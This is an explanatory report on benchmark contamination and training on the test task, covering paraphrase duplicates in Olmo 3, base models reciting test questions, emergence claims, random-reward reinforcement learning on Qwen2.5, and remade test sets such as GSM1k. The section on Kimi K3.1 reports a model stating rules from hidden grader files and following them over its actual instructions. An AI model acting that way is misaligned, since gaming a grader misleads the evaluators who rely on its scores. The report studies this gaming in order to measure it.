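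The Olmo team had already filtered its data. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the duplicates that remained:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 13-word match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own method | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's method | 0.78% | 0.04% |
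| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These figures probably understate what the filters would remove from raw web text, because the Olmo team's filtering should already have taken out many of the easy cases. Even so, string matching did poorly at catching paraphrases.

It is more debatable whether all these pairs should count as duplicates. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two problems looked different but had the same underlying algorithm. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of any consecutive numbers in a list. A program for the second problem also solves the first if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but noticing this takes a little of the reasoning that a programming test is meant to measure.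 Other pairs require no such reasoning. For example, MBPP asks for the volume of a sphere, which a large collection of code almost certainly contains.

### Practising on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested this directly. They split three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 further on copies of one half, with worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5. Some copies were exact. Others were semantic duplicates the researchers had generated, such as a murder mystery with a new story but the same logical structure. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves and on a control, a different benchmark in a related field.

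The percentages below are the model's scores. Ranges cover several kinds of semantic duplicate.

| Benchmark and control | Before | After exact copies: practised half / other half | After semantic duplicates: practised half / other half | Control: before / after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, with TrueDetective | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.3 / 28.3–29.8 |
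| ZebraLogic, with ARC-Challenge | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 50.1 / 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP, with HumanEval | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on mysteries whose copies it had not trained on, so it can't have memorized those answers. It had learned something useful for MuSR's mysteries in general, which is close to training on the test task. Training on ordinary Olmo data that resembled the questions without duplicating them produced no comparable gain on any of the benchmarks. Some of the improvement must also come from the quality of Claude's reasoning, since a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, raised the MuSR score only to about 82%.

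Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that the gain extends to other questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that it doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 already scored near chance on TrueDetective, so that benchmark may have been too hard to show any improvement. ARC-Challenge tests school science, not logic puzzles. On MBPP, the control rose by almost 12 points after training on semantic duplicates, which looks more like a broader gain in programming. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark's questions.

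The researchers also tried a more realistic dose. From the MBPP search they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, the models scored as follows on the *other* 125 questions:

| Model | Ordinary data | With semantic duplicates |
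|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% |

An advantage of 10 or 11 points could change the order of models on a leaderboard. But "realistic" needs qualification, because the rate comes from elementary Python exercises and the search had found no duplicates of MuSR. Since the researchers duplicated 125 questions at once, MuSR-style mysteries made up 5% of the training set. For Olmo 3, the two versions scored the same after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the version trained on ordinary data got worse.

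Spiesberger and colleagues studied small models and one open collection of data, and they caution that the much larger training runs at leading companies may behave differently. They warn readers not to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, because that would punish its developers for openness. They also say that their results do not debunk language models' abilities, since they think benchmark gains are partly shallow but still real.

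### Models that recite the test

Some exposure is much cruder. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the base versions of four Chinese closed-data models with downloadable weights. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing. Base versions have had little or no post-training, so they may write another test question after answering the first.

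They counted a test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question together with any answer options or accompanying passage and the reference answer, without having seen them in the prompt. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For the programming benchmark HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program did not count. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out four HumanEval problems in their original order, including the typo "examble".

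| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tencent Hy3-preview | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA leaked (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K leaked (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA leaked (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
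| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The last row shows what Qin and colleagues call the Anti-Hack score, which moves ERNIE from first place to last. This score is a lower bound on what a model would have scored without the leaks that the test detected, not an estimate of its real ability, because the model might have solved some leaked questions even if it had never seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66, but that does not mean it can solve only 4% of simple programming problems.

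The same figures allow a rough comparison that avoids this penalty. On GPQA, ERNIE answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly and about 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% overall, so ERNIE's lead seems to come from the leaked questions. On GSM8K, however, it answered about 86% of the unleaked questions correctly, compared with 91% overall. Either ERNIE is good at school mathematics or it had also been trained on the questions that it didn't recite.

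The second possibility is serious because the matching rule misses a lot of leaked material. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval but has stricter tests and, in some cases, different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6.1% of the question-and-solution pairs, so the adjustment leaves most of ERNIE's score on the benchmark in place. Qin and colleagues warn that a leak rate of zero does not prove that the training data was clean.

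The rule can also produce false alarms. For each of the four models, it flagged 13–14% of WinoGrande as leaked, but WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word. A model that has just read one sentence can easily write the other, and the researchers do not treat these matches as evidence of leakage.

### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1

Qin and colleagues also looked at post-training, building on a report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research. Terminal-Bench gives a model tasks to complete on a computer and grades the result with test files the model cannot see while it works. Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, stated rules from those hidden files as if they were part of its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one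 of the hidden rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the original rule.

One task is to write a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale, with no vocal ranges given. But when Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions, its output included all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

In their own replication on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Qin and colleagues found apparent hidden rules on 14.3% of tasks when Kimi K3.1 Pro worked normally, and on 51.5% when they wrote the start of its reasoning as a request to list its instructions. The figures for Kimi K3 were 1.6% and 9.1%. An automatic judge identified these cases, and some may be lucky guesses, since choirs have conventional ranges. But guessing does not easily explain such a large difference between two versions of the same model, or why the newer one would follow a rule that its instructions contradict.

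It is unclear exactly how Kimi K3.1 learned the rules. Its training text may have included the test files. It may also have been trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, where a model can learn a rule it was never shown if the grader rewards only certain answers. The researchers separately reproduced a drop in its score on MaxxBench, a benchmark of altered coding tasks.

### Reciting text that was not there

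A model's ability to recite a text does not prove that the exact text was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by removing the text from the training data and training again.

In one experiment, researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first 25 tokens, and found 151,598 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still finish up to about 40% of them.

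For every passage they checked that the model could still finish, Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates in the training data that the deletion had missed, so the completions were not creative. With a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model could still finish about 1% of the passages. These were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

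The team then exploited the weakness. They took recent texts, including a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, for example by replacing many tokens with random ones. No version shared a long run of tokens with the original. After brief training on such versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete one of the texts word for word. A dishonest developer could train on a benchmark in this way and truthfully report that its filter had found no overlap.

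These experiments make recitation weaker evidence that a model trained on an exact copy. Still, ERNIE's training data almost certainly contained the test questions or something very close to them. Liu and colleagues gave their models the first half of each passage, whereas ERNIE wrote whole questions that were not in its prompt, in the order of the test set and with the original typing error.

### What a decontamination statement establishes

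Many developers say little about the overlap between their training data and test data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 models and found information about this overlap for only nine. Four of those had public training data, and the developers of the other five published their methods and statistics. Spiesberger and colleagues later looked at nine model releases that described a filter for removing test data. Every method named in those releases worked by matching strings. Google mentioned a filter based on meaning for Gemini 2.5 but did not explain it.

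When a developer names its filter and the benchmarks it covers, outsiders have reason to believe that long word-for-word copies of those questions are mostly absent from the filtered data. A working 13-word filter, for example, would probably have stopped most of what ERNIE recited from HumanEval. But a developer can filter in good faith and still miss copies, as teams at OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI both did. A statement about pretraining data also doesn't cover post-training.

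A developer's statement that it removed exact copies of test questions barely lowers the chance that the model trained on a paraphrase. How much that matters depends on the test. An original problem that took an expert weeks to devise may have no paraphrases, in which case removing exact copies removes most of the risk. For an exercise like finding the volume of a sphere, the training data will contain the method whatever the developer does.

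*Benchmark Contamination*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that some leakage is inevitable even after filtering, and Anthropic seems to accept this. On SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, Anthropic therefore had a Claude model compare each answer with the reference solution and estimate how likely it was to have been memorized, allowing for code that any competent programmer would write.

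A developer's silence about filtering is not evidence that its training data is contaminated. DeepSeek publishes little about its data, yet its base model recited few test questions. Half of the ZebraLogic benchmark was in the training data for Olmo 3, even though its developers published all of that data.

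## Practice on the test's task and the appearance of sudden abilities

Training on the test task, as OpenAI did with GSM8K for GPT-4, can raise a model's score even if the model has seen none of the test questions. Practice improves a model's command of the subject and teaches it the conventions of the test. In MMLU, for example, each question has four options labelled A to D, and the model must answer with a letter. A model that has read few questions in this form may know the answer and still pick the wrong letter.

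Researchers do not generally regard training on the test task as cheating. Benchmarks used to come with a large training set for this purpose, and every competitor trained on the same examples. Developers of language models now choose their own training data, so two models can differ greatly in how much they were trained on a test's task, and outsiders usually can't find out how much training either received.

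Practice on a test's task undermines any claim that a model gained an ability without training for it. It also weakens the claim that the model's developer has found a better way to build models. Decontamination doesn't help with either problem, because the training data may contain no leaked questions.

### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much practice on a test's task distorts comparisons between models. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later. Around that time, developers' technical reports began to mention methods that amount to training on the test task. For example, Qwen's developers put instruction data into pretraining, and the developers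 of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly by checking which ones raised benchmark scores.

Models trained with more compute (more arithmetic operations) usually score higher, so the comparison had to allow for that. The researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N* + *r*

Here *C* is the compute used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, α is how fast they then rise, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

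The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same practice material and tested them again. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. Older models improved much more, often from chance level, while newer models improved little, as one would expect if they had already trained on plenty of similar material.

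As a check, the researchers recreated the original gap using only older models. They made two copies of each sufficiently large model, gave practice to only one, then gave more practice to both.

| Groups compared | Difference on MMLU (points) | Difference on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer and older models, after the same practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
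| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after more practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Another experiment makes it unlikely that leaked test questions explain the newer models' advantage on MMLU. On the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag, testers usually don't show the model a list of options. They compare the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage when tested this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Removing the lettered options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead there from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

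Giving every model the same practice also changed their ranking. Before the practice, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 for the same compute, and every Pythia model scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families scored almost the same for the same compute. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved 21.

These results are consistent with real progress by newer developers. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train but costs far more to run. The method assumes that the practice brought every model to the same level of preparation, and the researchers' main evidence for this is that the older models caught up. The method also requires permission to train the models, so nobody outside the companies could apply it freely to the strongest closed ones.

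### Jumps in ability and the scoring rule

The amount of practice also bears on claims that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Jason Wei and colleagues popularized such claims in 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability "emergent" if large models have it, small ones lack it, and nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

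If abilities do appear suddenly, developers can't be sure what their next model will be able to do. In a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei added that nobody had specified these abilities in training, where the model only learned to predict the next word. Wei also wrote that nobody had tested every possible task, so large models might have other abilities no one had noticed.

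Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in 2023 that the scoring rule creates the jumps. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. If that chance rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A tester who credits only completely correct answers will see almost no success and then a sudden improvement, although the model has been getting better all along.

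According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), the three researchers examined 29 scoring rules and found no emergent abilities under 25 of them. The other four were harsh, all-or-nothing rules. Nobody had reported emergent abilities in image models, but Schaeffer produced a jump in one by applying similarly harsh rules. Schaeffer concluded that if artificial general intelligence arrives, "we should be able to see it coming".

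Wei accepted that some jumps disappear under a scoring rule that gives partial credit, but denied that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and has little use for a rule that gives more credit for 37 than for −2.591. Wei also pointed to tasks where partial credit did not remove the jump, such as rewriting words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, where even the loss, the penalty used in training, improved abruptly. A smooth measure is useful for prediction only if someone can use it to work out when a model will start getting exact answers right, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could.

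Schaeffer's explanation fits arithmetic well, but it doesn't cover MMLU. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so there are no digits to get partly right. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rescored the models with the Brier score, which gives credit according to how much probability a model places on the right option, and the jump remained. Practice, however, moved it. They took the models from before November 2023 and tested them at intervals during training on multiple-choice questions:

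| Practice questions | Pretraining compute at which MMLU scores leave chance level (operations) | Variation in scores explained by a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The last column shows how well a straight line fits the scores against the logarithm of compute. Without practice, a model needed roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B to do better than guessing. After practice on 64,000 questions, the compute of Pythia 410M was enough, and scores rose so regularly that one could have predicted the large models' scores from those of the small ones. This partly provides the predictive method that Wei had found missing, though only for tasks with plenty of practice material.

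Wei's definition still holds in a weaker form, because larger models did learn to handle MMLU's questions from ordinary pretraining and smaller ones did not. That is much less mysterious than suddenly gaining knowledge of 57 subjects, and it is hard to establish for a model whose training data is undisclosed. If a company announces that its latest and largest model has an ability the previous one lacked, outsiders can't tell whether the extra size produced it or whether the company had added practice problems to the training data.

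### A stricter meaning of emergence

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think that neither a sudden jump nor a lack of explicit training should count as emergence. In physics, the word describes a system that has reorganized, suddenly or not, so that a much simpler description of it becomes possible. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and total mass, without following each molecule.

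By analogy, Krakauer and colleagues would call an ability of a language model emergent only if the network had formed compact internal concepts and used them to do the task. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, although nobody had shown it the board. Krakauer and colleagues regard even this case as uncertain, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and because the evidence that the model used it to choose moves was weak.

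They are more sceptical of jumps in test scores. A program that lacks its final loop fails every time until the programmer adds it, but nobody would call its success emergent. Training on huge amounts of human text may likewise build a procedure piece by piece until it starts to work.

Under this definition, whether an ability is emergent is largely separate from whether the model trained on the task. OthelloGPT's board representation might qualify even though the model trained only on Othello, while a model that solved a completely unfamiliar problem through thousands of unconnected tricks might not. The evidence has to come from inside the network, which outsiders can't examine in a closed model. Hidden training data still matters for generalization, one of the conditions Krakauer and colleagues list, because they find it hard to tell a general ability from the recall of similar examples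 without the data.

### Rewarding Qwen2.5 at random

A strange result from 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell what training has added to a model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a mathematics model from Alibaba with downloadable weights but undisclosed training data. At the time, many researchers used it to study reinforcement learning, usually with a grader that scores correct answers 1 and all others 0.

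In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the grader with progressively worse ones, including a coin toss, and measured how the model's score changed on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model had originally scored 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
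| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box, as the instructions asked | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. Shao and colleagues concluded that the training had brought out something the model already had. They identified one likely candidate, its habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. The model answered correctly 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

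In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can strengthen a habit because the training method has a safety limit on how far an update can move each token's probability, typically 20% either way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, illustrate the effect with a token that the model already gives a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit restricts only falls in the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and can reach both. Training with random rewards therefore tends to favour whatever the model was already confident about.

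Wu and colleagues suspected that the model was confident on MATH-500 because it had memorized the answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. From these partial problems, it reproduced the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also tested on LiveMathBench, a set of problems newer than the model, where it completed none exactly and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500, or text very close to it, was in the training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledged possible contamination involving the MATH dataset.

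For a clean comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions from random numbers. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on these expressions, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined it. Shao and colleagues had seen a similar contrast on AIME 2025, a competition held after the training cutoff of every model they used. The flawed rewards changed the AIME score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

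Wu and colleagues attribute most of the effect to contamination, which probably did contribute a great deal. But they go too far in saying that their arithmetic test rules out mathematical skill as an explanation. Working out a ten-step expression to many decimal places is a different task from solving a competition problem, and a model may have habits that help with one but not the other. They also found that some of the apparent gain on MATH-500 occurred because the chat format used in the experiment had lowered the model's starting score. Much of the training merely brought the model back to how well it performed without that format.

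### Random rewards with open training data

If random rewards raise scores by helping a model recall leaked answers, they should not help a model that never saw those answers. The Allen Institute's team tested this on Olmo 3, whose training data it had published and decontaminated, and found that training with random rewards did not improve the model's benchmark scores (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

This result supports the contamination explanation less strongly than it first appears to. Shao and colleagues had already found that random rewards did little for OLMo 2 or Llama, which they attributed to different habits from pretraining. A model might therefore fail to improve because its data was clean or because it had no useful habit to strengthen. The check also can detect only answers that the model knew before reinforcement learning began, so it would not have revealed the ZebraLogic puzzles later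 found in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

A later study found that random rewards can work without any leaked answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated 1,000 new arithmetic word problems and kept 200 for testing. They then applied reinforcement learning to saved copies of OLMo 2 from different points in its training:

| Copy of OLMo 2 | Score before | Average gain with correct rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
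|---|---|---|---|
| End of ordinary pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Shortly after the start of mid-training | 13.5% | not given here | 26.8 |

Mid-training is a later stage of training in which developers switch to a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of data. For OLMo 2, that mixture included GSM8K's training problems and similar material. The new test problems can't have leaked, but the model had trained on problems like them, and random rewards started to produce large gains soon after that training began. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that using generated problems does not rule out the model's familiarity with the procedures. The apparently sudden ability could therefore be another effect of training on the test task.

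One variation kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced each problem with random tokens. After training on this gibberish with random rewards, a copy of the model from the end of mid-training rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. With the instruction removed as well, no run scored above 23%. The questions and rewards contained no arithmetic to learn from, so the model must have had most of the skill before this training.

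These gains are erratic. Only four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average did very well, and across twelve copies from mid-training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The researchers also chose some of their settings after more than a thousand exploratory runs. They also report large gains for Olmo 3 late in mid-training, so the Allen Institute's negative result may depend on the benchmark and the settings.

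*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question. A gain from random rewards is a reason to look for contamination but doesn't prove it, and the absence of a gain doesn't prove that the data is clean. More important for claims about new abilities, even a 20-point rise after reinforcement learning may come from skills or answers the model already had.

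### Tasks made to order

Researchers could trace OLMo 2's practice to GSM8K because the Allen Institute published the model's training mixture. Closed models get much of their practice from private material, such as the office-work data OpenAI created for GPT-6 Astra. Developers can also build or buy practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model takes actions and a program checks the outcome. An environment might contain a copy of an accounting system and a folder of invoices, and reward the model for entering every invoice correctly.

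To teach the model to use software tools, the Olmo 3 team recorded AI agents using real online services to answer questions about scientific papers and the citations between them. The team has released these records, so anyone can check whether a test of literature search resembles the tasks Olmo 3 practiced.

A web search can't show whether a model practised on similar tasks that a company commissioned for its own use, because those tasks were never on the web. A tester might search for a new benchmark question about invoices, find nothing similar, and wrongly conclude that the task was unfamiliar to a model that had practised on thousands like it. Training and benchmark tasks may well be alike even if nobody copied anything, because the accountants who write them all draw on ordinary accounting work.

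Giving every model the same preparation also fails as a remedy when a developer has trained its model on proprietary task data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that such training could be difficult to correct for, since testers have no equivalent material to give the other models. Good public substitutes exist for school mathematics, but probably not for many kinds of professional work.

### Practice as the aim of development

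Many developers would reply that they are supposed to train models on useful tasks. A customer who needs invoices processed has no reason to prefer a model that learned the job without practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues sympathize with this view and compare training on the test task to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers did not ban such training, and athletes came to see it as excellent preparation. The researchers think forbidding training on the test task is hopeless and want testers to adjust for it instead.

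Krakauer and colleagues doubt that this kind of development leads to intelligence. They compare language models to calculators, which have many excellent built-in procedures but can't adapt them to new purposes. In their view, training for one benchmark after another produces more such procedures. A person with real understanding can solve more problems with less knowledge by reusing what they have learned, for instance by applying the inverse square law to light after learning it for gravity.

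Evidence from Olmo 3 suggests that practice can carry over at least to other tests of the same skill. During development, the team used IFEval, a benchmark that measures how precisely a model follows instructions, and kept a second benchmark, IFBench, for checking the result. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller reasoning model's score from 75.9% to 88.2% on IFEval and from 28.3% to 41.6% on IFBench, so the gain in percentage points was just as large on the benchmark that had not guided the team's decisions.

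On ZebraLogic, one version of Olmo 3 gained 4.5 points while training on leaked puzzles. It had already gained 10.4 points in the previous training stage, where Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies or paraphrases of the puzzles. They attribute that larger gain to better logical reasoning in general.

However, practice on too narrow a range of tasks can harm a model's general performance. When the Olmo 3 team applied reinforcement learning to IFEval-style tasks alone, the model followed instructions more precisely but did worse on AlpacaEval, a test of the general quality of its answers. Training on a mixture of tasks improved its IFEval results by a similar amount without making it worse on AlpacaEval.

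## Tests written after training, and what a drop in score shows

If a model does well on a benchmark because its training data contained the questions, it should do worse on new questions of the same kind. A tester can check this on a closed model, without seeing its training data, by writing a new test that matches the old benchmark and comparing the model's two scores.

A lower score on the new questions may only mean that they are harder. To allow for this, the tester needs reference models that can't have seen the old questions, for instance because their developers trained them before the benchmark came out. Any drop in the reference models' scores must come from the questions themselves. Subtracting it leaves the part that needs another explanation:

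excess drop = (model's old score − model's new score) − (references' old score − references' new score)

Suppose a model scores 88% on the old questions and 76% on the new ones, while the reference models average 64% and 59%. The model has dropped by 12 points and the reference models by 5, so the excess drop is 7 points. If the reference models had also dropped by 12 points, the comparison would give no reason to suspect the model. If the reference models had gained 3 points, the new questions would be easier, and even a model that scored 88% both times would have an excess drop of 3 points.

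An excess drop shows that the old score overstated how well the model handles questions of that kind, but not why. The developer may have trained on leaked questions, or built several versions of the model and released the one that did best on the benchmark. The drop also doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, since the model in the example still answered 76% of the new questions correctly.

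Small tests make the comparison unreliable. For a model that gets about 80% right, chance alone can move the score by about 2.5 points either way on a test of 1,000 questions, and by about 14 points on a test of 30.

### Why scores fell on a remade ImageNet

An example from image recognition shows why the subtraction is necessary. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers have used for years to compare programs that name the object in a picture. The training images are public and separate from the test images, so nobody suspected that programs had been secretly trained on the test images. The worry was that researchers had spent almost a decade adjusting their programs to do well on the same test images.

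In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test by repeating the original procedure. They took 10,000 images from the same website, uploaded at around the same time, and paid workers to pick out the correctly labelled ones under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best program dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%.

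Chance could account for only about one point of the drop. If researchers had caused the rest by tuning their programs to the old test, the newest programs should have lost the most, because their designers had more earlier results to build on. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the better programs lost slightly less.

Recht and colleagues then looked at how the images were chosen. For each image they knew what share of workers had accepted it as an example of its label, and they assembled three versions of the new test:

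| Version of the new test | Average share of workers who accepted an image | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 |
| Only images that at least 70% accepted | 85% | −3.2 |
| The most widely accepted images | 93% | +2.1 |

All three versions contained correctly labelled pictures from the same source, yet accuracy varied by 14 points among them. A small difference in how people select test items can therefore cause a large drop in scores without any contamination.

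The leading explanation for the drop is that the new images were harder, although nobody has fully worked out why. The matched version had about the same acceptance rate as the original test (71%), yet accuracy on it was still almost 12 points lower. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that years of adjustment had inflated every program's score by the same amount.

Their results also show that reference models should be about as capable as the model under test. A straight line fits the ImageNet scores well:

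new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a program that scored 80% on the old test would lose 11.4 points, and one that scored 60% would lose 13.6. A tester who used the weaker program's drop as the reference for the stronger one would subtract about two points too many.

### A second set of school mathematics problems

The best-known test of this kind for language models is GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created it at the company Scale AI to match GSM8K, and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They showed people three GSM8K problems at a time and asked them to write new ones of similar difficulty without help from any AI model. Of the 2,108 problems they collected, they kept 1,205 after checks and a final selection to match the numerical size of GSM8K's answers.

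The team tested whether the two sets were equally hard in several ways. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 of the new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on text older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. These two are the formula's reference models, but they are weak evidence, because a model that solves few problems of either kind has little room to drop. The results from people are more convincing, and suggest that the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

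The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. Models from Microsoft's Phi family and the French company Mistral scored lower at almost every size. The strongest models of the time, including the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

Even the models whose scores dropped could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still answered more than half of the GSM1k problems correctly, which put it close to Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. So such models do more than recite answers, but their GSM8K scores could not be taken at face value.

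To find out whether leaked questions had caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose (a rank correlation of 0.36). Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded steps of reasoning, and the researchers suspect that information about the solutions leaked through this grader. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their public training data contained a few GSM8K questions.

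The strongest models' scores did not drop, perhaps because their developers removed the test questions from the training data more carefully, or perhaps because the models had learned to solve such problems so well that having seen some of them made no difference. Zhang and colleagues prefer the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for that model alone.

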